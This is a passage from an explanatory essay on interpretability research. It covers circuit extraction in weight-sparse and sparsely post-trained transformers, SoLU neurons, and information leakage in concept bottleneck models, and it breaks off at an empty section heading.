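To isolate a circuit, Gao and colleagues freeze the trained model and learn a mask over its nodes. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Each node has a trainable number τᵢ, which determines what happens to its activation xᵢ:

xᵢ stays as it is if τᵢ > 0; otherwise its average over the training data replaces it

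The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. As with codebooks, the search relies on an approximate gradient. Gao and colleagues aim for a task loss of 0.15 nats, at which the pruned model typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.86. They then count the edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect the surviving nodes. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller by this count.

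### How a sparse model closes a string

The sparse model's circuit for closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last position is always the same positive number, so the head attends wherever the first neuron was active.

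Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other positions. The share of attention on the mark is then

e⁶/(e⁶ + 50) ≈ 403/453 ≈ 0.89

The head therefore copies 89% of the type value to the last position. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood it without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are messier. The one that counts how deeply lists are nested has six main channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

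### Circuits that the search creates

An optimised mask can make even a random network perform a task, so the search for circuits may build ones that the sparse model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports evidence of this in two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10.

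Some nodes also changed their role. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative for female names and near zero for male names, but it was positive for male names in the intact model.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can then choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The unpruned model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first person. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the opposite of the second person's gender and were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence.

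Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average values, and notes that using averages might have produced more faithful but larger circuits. The model's final rescaling step also lets the search find misleadingly small circuits. Pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

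Gao and colleagues ran the same search on both kinds of model, so the 16-fold difference still reflects something about the models. But it is a difference between the smallest circuits the search can assemble, which may be smaller than the circuits the models use.

### What a single weight does

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying one nonzero weight at a time, on varied text instead of a chosen task. They set each weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

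To test a rule f, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the original loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored where f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

The rule passes if restoring the weight only at the positions where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it at all the other positions recovers at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that fit almost everything.

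| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference holds for several choices of language model and threshold. One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers in general, but its nine input weights had more specific rules, such as for numbers with one, two or three digits. However, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

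We can't tell from the low rates for the dense models whether their computation is sparse. Under superposition, even simple operations would share so many weights that no single weight would have a short description. Individual weights in the dense models also had smaller effects, so the language model had less evidence to use.

### The price of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability. Part of the reason is hardware, since an H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion otherwise. The training method also wastes compute because many neurons end up doing nothing.

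With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved the predictions, because training had more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

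Comparing models at equal loss hides this extra compute. Under the plain power law used earlier, 100 times the compute would lower an ordinary model's loss by about 24%. This is a rough estimate because the exponent comes from different data and a much narrower range of compute, but the difference in performance is far from small.

A dense network's computation could already be sparse even if a sparse network needs many more neurons to match its performance. The dense network may be simulating a much larger sparse one through superposition, and the extra neurons would be needed to write that network out in full. But a sparse replacement would also need many more neurons if the dense network relied on thousands of small contributions. To choose between these explanations, we need a way to compare the two networks' computations.

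### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates between the two residual streams. Its encoder fᵢ predicts the sparse model's stream from the dense one, and its decoder gᵢ does the reverse:

fᵢ(dense streamᵢ) ≈ sparse streamᵢ

gᵢ(sparse streamᵢ) ≈ dense streamᵢ

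Training also uses hybrid runs. The dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its residual stream, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers, or the other way round. The final predictions have to match those of the original dense model. The sparse model therefore has to adapt to the dense one, which stays unchanged and can still be tested.

In one test, Gao and colleagues took a channel in a four-layer sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", though the effect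 was weaker.

These edits show that the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model closes strings with two neurons and one attention head. One could probably find a similar direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from those on single-quoted ones.

Predicting an unexpected failure is more informative. The sparse model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The model should therefore misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it does. Dense models of similar ability, which Gao and colleagues had not trained to imitate the sparse one, made the same error.

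This is good evidence that the dense models also rely on some kind of average. It is weaker evidence that they use a small circuit, because attention computes weighted averages in every transformer, and a mechanism spread over many heads could have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. That could be because some tokens are harder to predict.

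Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that training a separate sparse model takes a lot of computation, and that the sparse model may not represent the original faithfully. Starting from the original model's weights avoids at least some of that computation.

### Making attention sparse after training

Florent Draye, Anson Lei and colleagues did this for attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. In ordinary attention, every available position gets a nonzero weight, however small. They added a gate to each connection between a current position i and an earlier or equal position j:

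Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) · vⱼ

Here q, k and v are the head's queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When a gate is closed, no information passes through that connection.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss L stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it looks for the solution to

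max over λ ≥ 0, min over the weights: Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) + λ(L − τ)

If the loss is above the target, λ grows and training puts more weight on prediction. If the loss is below it, λ shrinks and training closes more gates. The small drop in performance is therefore set in advance, and the experiment measures how few connections the model can use while meeting the target.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left | Sequence length | Connections per head and token |
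|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 64 tokens | about 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 512 tokens | about 1.1 |

The last column assumes that the percentages count only connections to current or earlier positions. On average, a position in a 512-token sequence can attend to 256.5 positions, and 0.44% of that is about 1.1 connections per head. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads, so more than a thousand connections per token remain across the network. This is a large reduction, but a computation can still be distributed across a thousand connections.

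The sequences were short, and long texts might need connections that short ones don't. In a preliminary test with sequences of 8,192 tokens, Draye and colleagues cut a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 0.4% of its connections. It retrieved a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a dense version. At that length, 0.4% is about 16 connections per head for each token. The same percentage can mean many more connections in a long sequence than in a short one.

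Circuits also became smaller. GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence before sparse training, and 9 after it. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed up to about four times fewer heads and up to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler organisation, because the sparse GPT-2 had about 450 times fewer active connections overall.

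### An available solution and the one in use

Draye and colleagues say their results suggest that much of attention's computation "is redundant". This could mean either that the removed connections contributed almost nothing to the original model, or that they contributed a lot and other connections took over their function during training.

Suppose 100 heads each supply a hundredth of an answer x:

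y = w₁x + w₂x + … + w₁₀₀x, with every w equal to 0.01

Any weights that add up to 1 give the same output, so training can gradually raise w₁ to 1 and lower the others to 0 without increasing the loss. The resulting network uses one head and performs exactly as well as before, although the original relied equally on all 100. Deleting 99 heads from the original without retraining would have reduced the output to 1% of its proper size.

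In this example, a sparse solution existed close to the original network, but the original network did not use it. Sparse post-training can show that such a solution exists, but showing that the network already used it would require finding the same division of labour in the network before sparse training.

A remark by Draye and colleagues about a different method suggests that the sparsity wasn't there before training. They say that imposing a hard top-k limit on a trained model, so that each position attends only to its k highest-scoring positions, "directly breaks model performance". This tests the model with its weights frozen, and failure followed by successful retraining fits the example of 100 heads. The result resembles what happened when Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to frozen networks.

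But top-k may be the wrong limit for a frozen test. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend somewhere. This is probably why heads in the later layers of dense GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token. Top-k could keep these strong but useless connections and remove weaker ones that matter. Gates let a head close every connection and output nothing, and in the sparse GPT-2, heads from the sixth layer onwards paid almost no attention to the first token. Some of the removed connections were therefore probably redundant in the stronger sense, though this doesn't tell us how many.

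Draye and colleagues also compared GPT-2 before and after sparse training. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many heads were compared, since two random lists from GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by 7% if each had ten heads and 42% if each had sixty. They also compared the connections left open in each sparse head with an equal number of the strongest connections in the original head. Only 5% to 10% were the same, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

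If sparse training had only deleted unimportant connections, we would expect much more overlap. The placeholders complicate this comparison because they are among the dense model's strongest connections but not the most useful. Still, Draye and colleagues conclude that "sparse models do not simply preserve a pruned version of the dense circuit", and they see the reorganisation as the purpose of the method. This is a reasonable aim, but it means the sparse model's simplicity is mostly evidence about what training can produce.

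### What matching outputs can establish

Draye and colleagues also used distillation, which trains the sparse model to reproduce the original's output probabilities. They say this helps keep the model's behaviour unchanged. A close match in these probabilities is stronger evidence of unchanged behaviour than an equal average loss, but it applies only to the kinds of text tested, and two models can agree on every output while computing it differently.

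In one of their experiments, they trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with a penalty on connections. Both got the sums right in the examples they show, so the answers alone would not distinguish the models, but their attention patterns differed. The ordinary model spread information across all the positions. In the sparse model, the first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the second attended to the carry when there was one.

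Distillation can even favour the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. In a toy model with known logical operations, these transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations. Their outputs matched the model's, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps. Draye and colleagues used the same kind of transcoder to trace how features affect one another in GPT-2. They found that an average link between features depended on 3.4 times fewer heads after sparse training, but those links may not reflect how the model computes its outputs.

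Bridges require more than matching final outputs. Either model must be able to continue the other's computation from any layer, so the sparse model can't simply delay a step that the dense model has already completed. It could still do the computation within each layer differently.

### Comparing circuits before and after

A model may have more than one circuit for the same task, which makes it hard to compare a dense and a sparse model by locating a circuit in each and measuring the overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because many different subsets of a large number of contributions have almost the same sum. Two circuits in the dense model might therefore overlap as little as a circuit in the dense model and one in the sparse model.

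The circuit found for a task also depends on how the task is worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. They found no strong evidence that weight sparsity solves this problem. A fair comparison of sparse and dense models therefore has to use the same sentences for both and report how much circuits vary within each model.

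*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares dense and weight-sparse transformers trained to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, the overlap in groups of connections was low, sometimes close to what random selection would give. The ten highest-ranked attention heads seemed to match much better, but many heads had tied scores, and the match fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first heads in the list, can select the same heads in both models even if the models have nothing in common.

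Low overlap of this kind doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in a model trained separately. Matching heads by number makes more sense when one model started from the other's weights, as in Draye and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, researchers need to match components by what they do.

An algorithm's simplicity doesn't determine how a dense model implements it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares closing a quotation with choosing the right closing bracket. Both tasks amount to detecting an opening symbol and copying its type, but in the paper's dense model, a small circuit could account for one much better than the other. The neat quote-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model is therefore a poor guide to how many parts a dense model would use.

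### Tests that could settle the matter

A more direct test for sparse attention would apply the sparse model's gates to the original model. For each input, researchers would record which gates are open in the sparse model, then run the original GPT-2 with only those connections and its weights unchanged. They could replace the other connections with their average contributions, so that removing placeholder attention would do less damage. A small rise in loss would be strong evidence that the original already sent its information along these routes. A large rise would suggest that the routes became sufficient only through retraining.

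Researchers could use bridges to test a whole circuit instead of a single edit. They would change the type of quotation mark at an early layer in both models and check whether the same changes followed in each later layer. They would also block the step the sparse circuit depends on and see whether the dense model failed in the same way. If the final answers agreed but the intermediate changes did not, the models would share a representation but not the mechanism.

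Repeating the sparse training could also help. Suppose researchers make five sparse versions of network A and five of network B. If A's versions resemble each other more than they resemble B's, something in A must have shaped them. If all ten look alike, the task probably has one sparse solution that is easy to find, and we learn little about A from the similarity.

Circuits sometimes agree closely across seeds. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a search kept about 28% of the possible attention routes in a transformer, and 17 of the 18 retained routes were the same for all three seeds. If routes were chosen at random, a route kept for one seed would also be kept for both of the others about 8% of the time. By contrast, Drori's 100 searches of a single model produced circuits that behaved quite differently on new sentences. Researchers should therefore repeat the circuit search as well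 as the sparse training, because they may otherwise mistake variation in the search for a difference between models.

Ordinary training provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a sparse replacement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia 410M. After the models had learned the skill, their performance stayed constant, but the number of neurons needed for the same degree of control over the verb kept falling until it levelled off about halfway through training. Two runs that had sudden jumps in the loss showed the opposite trend, with substantially more neurons involved.

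So a network can move from a denser solution to a sparser one without a penalty on the number of parts it uses. This supports native sparsity more directly than a model trained to be sparse does. But the evidence covers only neurons at one position in the sentence, for one grammatical skill, and each of those neurons can take input from all 1,024 entries of the residual stream.

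## How does information get past a bottleneck?

Some information gets around a bottleneck through a path the bottleneck doesn't block, such as the residual stream in the codebook models. Information may also pass through the bottleneck itself, in values small enough to be overlooked or under a label that describes something else.

### Small activations that grow back

Researchers at Anthropic designed softmax linear units, or SoLU, to make each neuron respond to a single concept. Instead of working separately, the neurons in a layer compete:

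SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values taking most of the total. The layer then multiplies each neuron's value by its share. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The layer therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than one that has a neuron to itself, which favors giving each feature its own neuron.

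At first, models with SoLU performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a layer normalisation after the SoLU, which subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the gap disappeared. In models with up to about 50 billion parameters, the loss was mostly within 0.01 nats of an ordinary model's. The neurons still looked easier to interpret. People who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible rule for about 60% of them, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although in the largest model the figures were only 42% and 33%.

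Layer normalisation gives the same output whether a vector is large or small. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature puts a value of 4 on a single neuron, and another puts a value of 2 on each of four neurons, so both vectors have a length of 4.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4 on one, 0 on seven | 2 on four, 0 on four |
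| After SoLU | 3.5 on one, 0 on seven | 0.44 on four, 0 on four |
| After normalisation | 2.65 on one, −0.38 on seven | 1 on four, −1 on four |

SoLU shrinks the second vector, which spreads the feature across neurons, to a quarter of the first vector's length. Normalisation then makes the two equally long again, so the next part of the network receives the spread-out feature at full strength. *Softmax Linear Units* interpreted the neurons before normalisation, where values of 0.44 are easy to dismiss.

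When the spread-out feature is active at the same time as a feature with its own neuron, and the two are on different neurons, the spread-out feature shifts its neurons by only about 0.2 after normalisation, compared with 2 when it is alone. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that features with their own neurons dominate in SoLU models when present, and that other features have a large effect only when none of the first kind is active.

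To look for hidden features, the researchers collected examples of text at every level of a neuron's activation, both before and after normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large, and the researchers saw the same pattern in other neurons they examined.

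The result also weakens the 60% figure, because the people judging the neurons saw only the strongest activations. The researchers later added a note that strong activations are a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning overall, at least once people design models to look good on that measure.

They also saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came when the network could use spread-out features again. That is plausible, but they had originally added the normalisation to make training easier, and that may also have contributed to the recovery.

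### Models with named concepts

In SoLU models, researchers have to work out what each neuron means. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the meanings assigned in advance. A concept predictor g turns an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for a list of concepts such as "black wings". A label predictor f then uses only those scores to predict the target y, such as the bird's species:

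ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A person can see which concepts led to a prediction. They can also correct a wrong concept score and rerun the label predictor, which researchers call an intervention.

The scores can be hard or soft. A hard score is 0 or 1. A soft score is usually a probability, such as 0.83, and most models use soft scores because they work better. There are also three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, researchers train the concept predictor first and then train the label predictor on its outputs. Joint training does both at once and minimises

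task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Joint training gives the concept predictor an obvious reason to put extra information into its scores, since anything that helps the label predictor lowers the total.

### Predicting parity from absent digits

Information can leak through a bottleneck even with sequential training, where the concept predictor never sees the target. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The label predictor should therefore have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

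The concept predictor only had to output a probability near zero for every image, but the exact value still varied. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differed most, and that position alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. The label predictor learned to use these variations. In a similar experiment, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, got 67% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

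Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concepts with no meaning. Each concept recorded which side of a random boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell whether a digit was odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard scores | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

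A similar network that saw the images directly reached 99%. A model with 100 soft concepts can therefore perform well even if the concepts have nothing to do with the task, so its accuracy is poor evidence that someone chose the right ones. Hard scores reduced the problem but did not solve it, because 100 yes-or-no answers together still contain a lot of information about where an image lies.

Leakage can also make up for a concept missing from the list. In another test, the target was positive if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. The signs of those two numbers agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the model has to guess, so with only those signs it could be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained model with soft scores got more than 90%. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare variable for the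 missing concept, but information about the third number still leaked into the scores for the other two, and the spare variable didn't reliably learn the missing concept.

### Measuring the leak

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the soft scores Ĉ give about the target Y when the true hard concepts C are already known:

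I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a model has one concept, "red wings", and must tell species A from species B. The four kinds of bird below are equally common.

| Species | Red wings | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.1 |
| B | No | 0.3 |
| A | Yes | 0.7 |
| B | Yes | 0.9 |

Rounding the scores gives the right concept every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. Knowing only whether the wings are red leaves two equally likely species, so H(Y | C) is 1 bit. The soft score identifies the species exactly, so H(Y | Ĉ, C) is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit. If the scores were noisier and identified the species correctly 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

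In the parity experiment without 4s and 5s, knowing the true concepts leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about parity. An accuracy of 69% means that at most 0.89 bits remained once the scores were known, so at least 0.11 bits leaked. The leak could be larger, since a better label predictor might have extracted more.

For real models, researchers have to estimate the two entropies. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difference between them by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the soft scores, then subtracting the second classifier's loss from the first's. On artificial data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the built-in leakage. A few estimates on the smallest datasets were negative, though the true difference cannot be, so small positive estimates may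 also be unreliable.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where the leak occurs. They fit a tree to the hard concepts, then take each group of examples that the tree can't divide further and check whether the soft scores can divide it. Both steps require the same minimum group size, so any new division has to come from the extra information in the scores. A user can then see which predictions depend on leakage.

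The definition measures what the scores add to the labels, but not whether the labels mean anything, which is a gap the random concepts illustrate. A model that uses the true hard labels has zero leakage by definition, even if those labels come from 100 random boundaries that together provide most of the information the task needs.

### Predicting a concept is not a limit

The usual training objective, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, never penalises a variable for holding more than its concept. Their remedy is to predict in the opposite direction as well. If a variable z contains only its concept, then someone who knows the concept should be able to predict z. For a yes-or-no concept, their method sets a target t of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds a penalty for missing it:

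total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ(z − t)²

It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to z. The penalty pulls z towards the same value for all images with black wings, and the noise hides the small differences that remain. The constant γ sets how strict the bottleneck is.

One test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a coloured room. The task was to name the object's shape, but the concepts described other properties of the scene, which are nearly useless for identifying shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model still reached 100% accuracy. With the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 30%, roughly what is possible from the concepts alone. So nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from information that its concept labels didn't describe.

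Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage through properties left out of the concept list, such as the colours of the floor and walls. The ordinary model's variables removed 18% of the uncertainty about these colours, beyond what the concepts already explained. A mild penalty cut this to 2.5%, but the model still named the shape correctly 100% of the time. The shape itself must therefore have been leaking. The measure based on the target would have detected this, but a check on floor and wall colours can't.

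The ordinary model's variables also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Even the mild penalty brought this figure to zero. Information that doesn't help the task is easy to remove, because losing it doesn't worsen the model's performance.

### The right species from the wrong concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so many newer models get their concept scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The score for "black wings" is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the phrase. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested how often such scores are right, using photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 312 attributes. CLIP was barely better than chance at telling which attributes a bird had. Its AUC, the probability of ranking an image with the attribute above one without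 it, was 0.57 for the larger of two versions.

Models built on these scores still classified the birds well. Each model selects a few concepts per image and uses only those. Precision is the share of selected concepts that the bird has.

| Source of the scores | Selection method | Species accuracy | Precision | Concepts selected per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | ℓ₀ | 83.2% | 0.153 | about 51 |
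| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.182 | about 14 |
| Trained on attribute labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.538 | about 11 |

With the same selection method, the two sources of scores gave almost the same species accuracy, though one model's concepts were right three times as often as the other's. The most accurate model had a concept precision of 0.153. In two examples from Panousis and Marcos, the birds had 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.09.

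Each score measures the image's vector along some direction, and 312 such measurements preserve a lot of information about the image, whatever they are called. As in the random-concept experiment, the label predictor only needs the measurements to differ between species, so the "black wings" score doesn't have to have anything to do with wings.

Panousis and Marcos propose scoring models by Clarity, the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of concepts not selected), so that one very low value greatly lowers the score. In a study, 50 people saw only the selected concepts and judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. Their average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). But trust is different from faithfulness, because a model can select correct concepts while its soft scores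 carry other information.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of the leakage described above as a defect is necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. An animal classifier with no concept for scales, for example, will classify reptiles poorly. If the concepts leave out something the task depends on, a model without leakage can't be accurate, however well researchers train it. People who want accurate predictions will then use an ordinary network, which gives them no concepts.

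Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. Write R for all the remainders together, and use the subscript −i for every concept except the i-th. Then

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

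Sufficiency means that the remainders hold all the information from the input that the task requires beyond the concepts. Localisation means that the part a person can correct contributes as much to the prediction as the real concept would. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss to training, calculated with every concept set to its true value. This trains the label predictor to work with corrected concepts as well as predicted ones.

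The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra unlabeled variables, called a side channel. The comparison model used independent training and leaked very little.

| | Leaky model | Model with little leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept prediction (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model was also more accurate after people corrected its concepts. It did better with several concepts corrected than the less leaky model did with all 22 corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, while two copies of the less leaky model trained from different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the second task loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the less leaky model.

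On these standard measures, the leaky model looks at least as interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that no one can falsify the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable until its supporters define "interpretable". That is a fair challenge to much of the literature, which often uses the word without defining it.

The definition of faithfulness used here makes the claim testable, and by that definition the leaky model does worse. Its accuracy is 26 points higher because of information outside the concepts, so a list of its concepts leaves out much of what produced its predictions. Looking only at the top five weights can hide this, because 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. A model without leakage can fully explain its predictions even with an incomplete list of concepts, contrary to Espinosa Zarlenga's reply. Its concepts are a poor guide to the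 bird's species, but they still determine everything the model outputs, including its mistakes.

The leaky model is the better choice for someone who mainly wants an accurate classifier that accepts corrections, but it only partially explains why it gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga considers partial explanations useful, since experts' own explanations are often partial too. The paper leaves open the concern that leaked information may include shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem.

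### Corrections that make predictions worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later tested the claim about corrections more strictly in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. Even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions, correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm.

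Suppose, for example, that a bird's species depends only on whether its wings are black, and the concept predictor always gets this wrong in dark photographs. If the side channel indicates when a photograph is dark, the label predictor can learn to reverse the wing score in those photographs, and it will be right every time. If a person then corrects the wing score in a dark photograph, the label predictor still reverses it, and the prediction becomes wrong. This model meets both conditions exactly.

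Training with all the concepts corrected would penalise that behaviour, but people rarely correct everything. A doctor might check three concepts out of 50, and the label predictor then receives a mixture of corrected and uncorrected scores that neither of its training losses covered. Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average loss.

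| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Worst rise along the way | Orders with a harmful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all concepts corrected | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| The same, with a penalty for harmful steps | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either addition, correcting every concept raised the loss by 0.0198. Training with all concepts corrected fixed the end result, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction. The new penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss:

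penalty = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The increases were small, and a point counts as harmful even if the increase is slight, so 91.2% sounds worse than it is. Species accuracy was about 78% under every kind of training. Still, the harm grew as the concept lists became less complete, and the argument for leakage is strongest when the lists are incomplete.

### What the repairs cost

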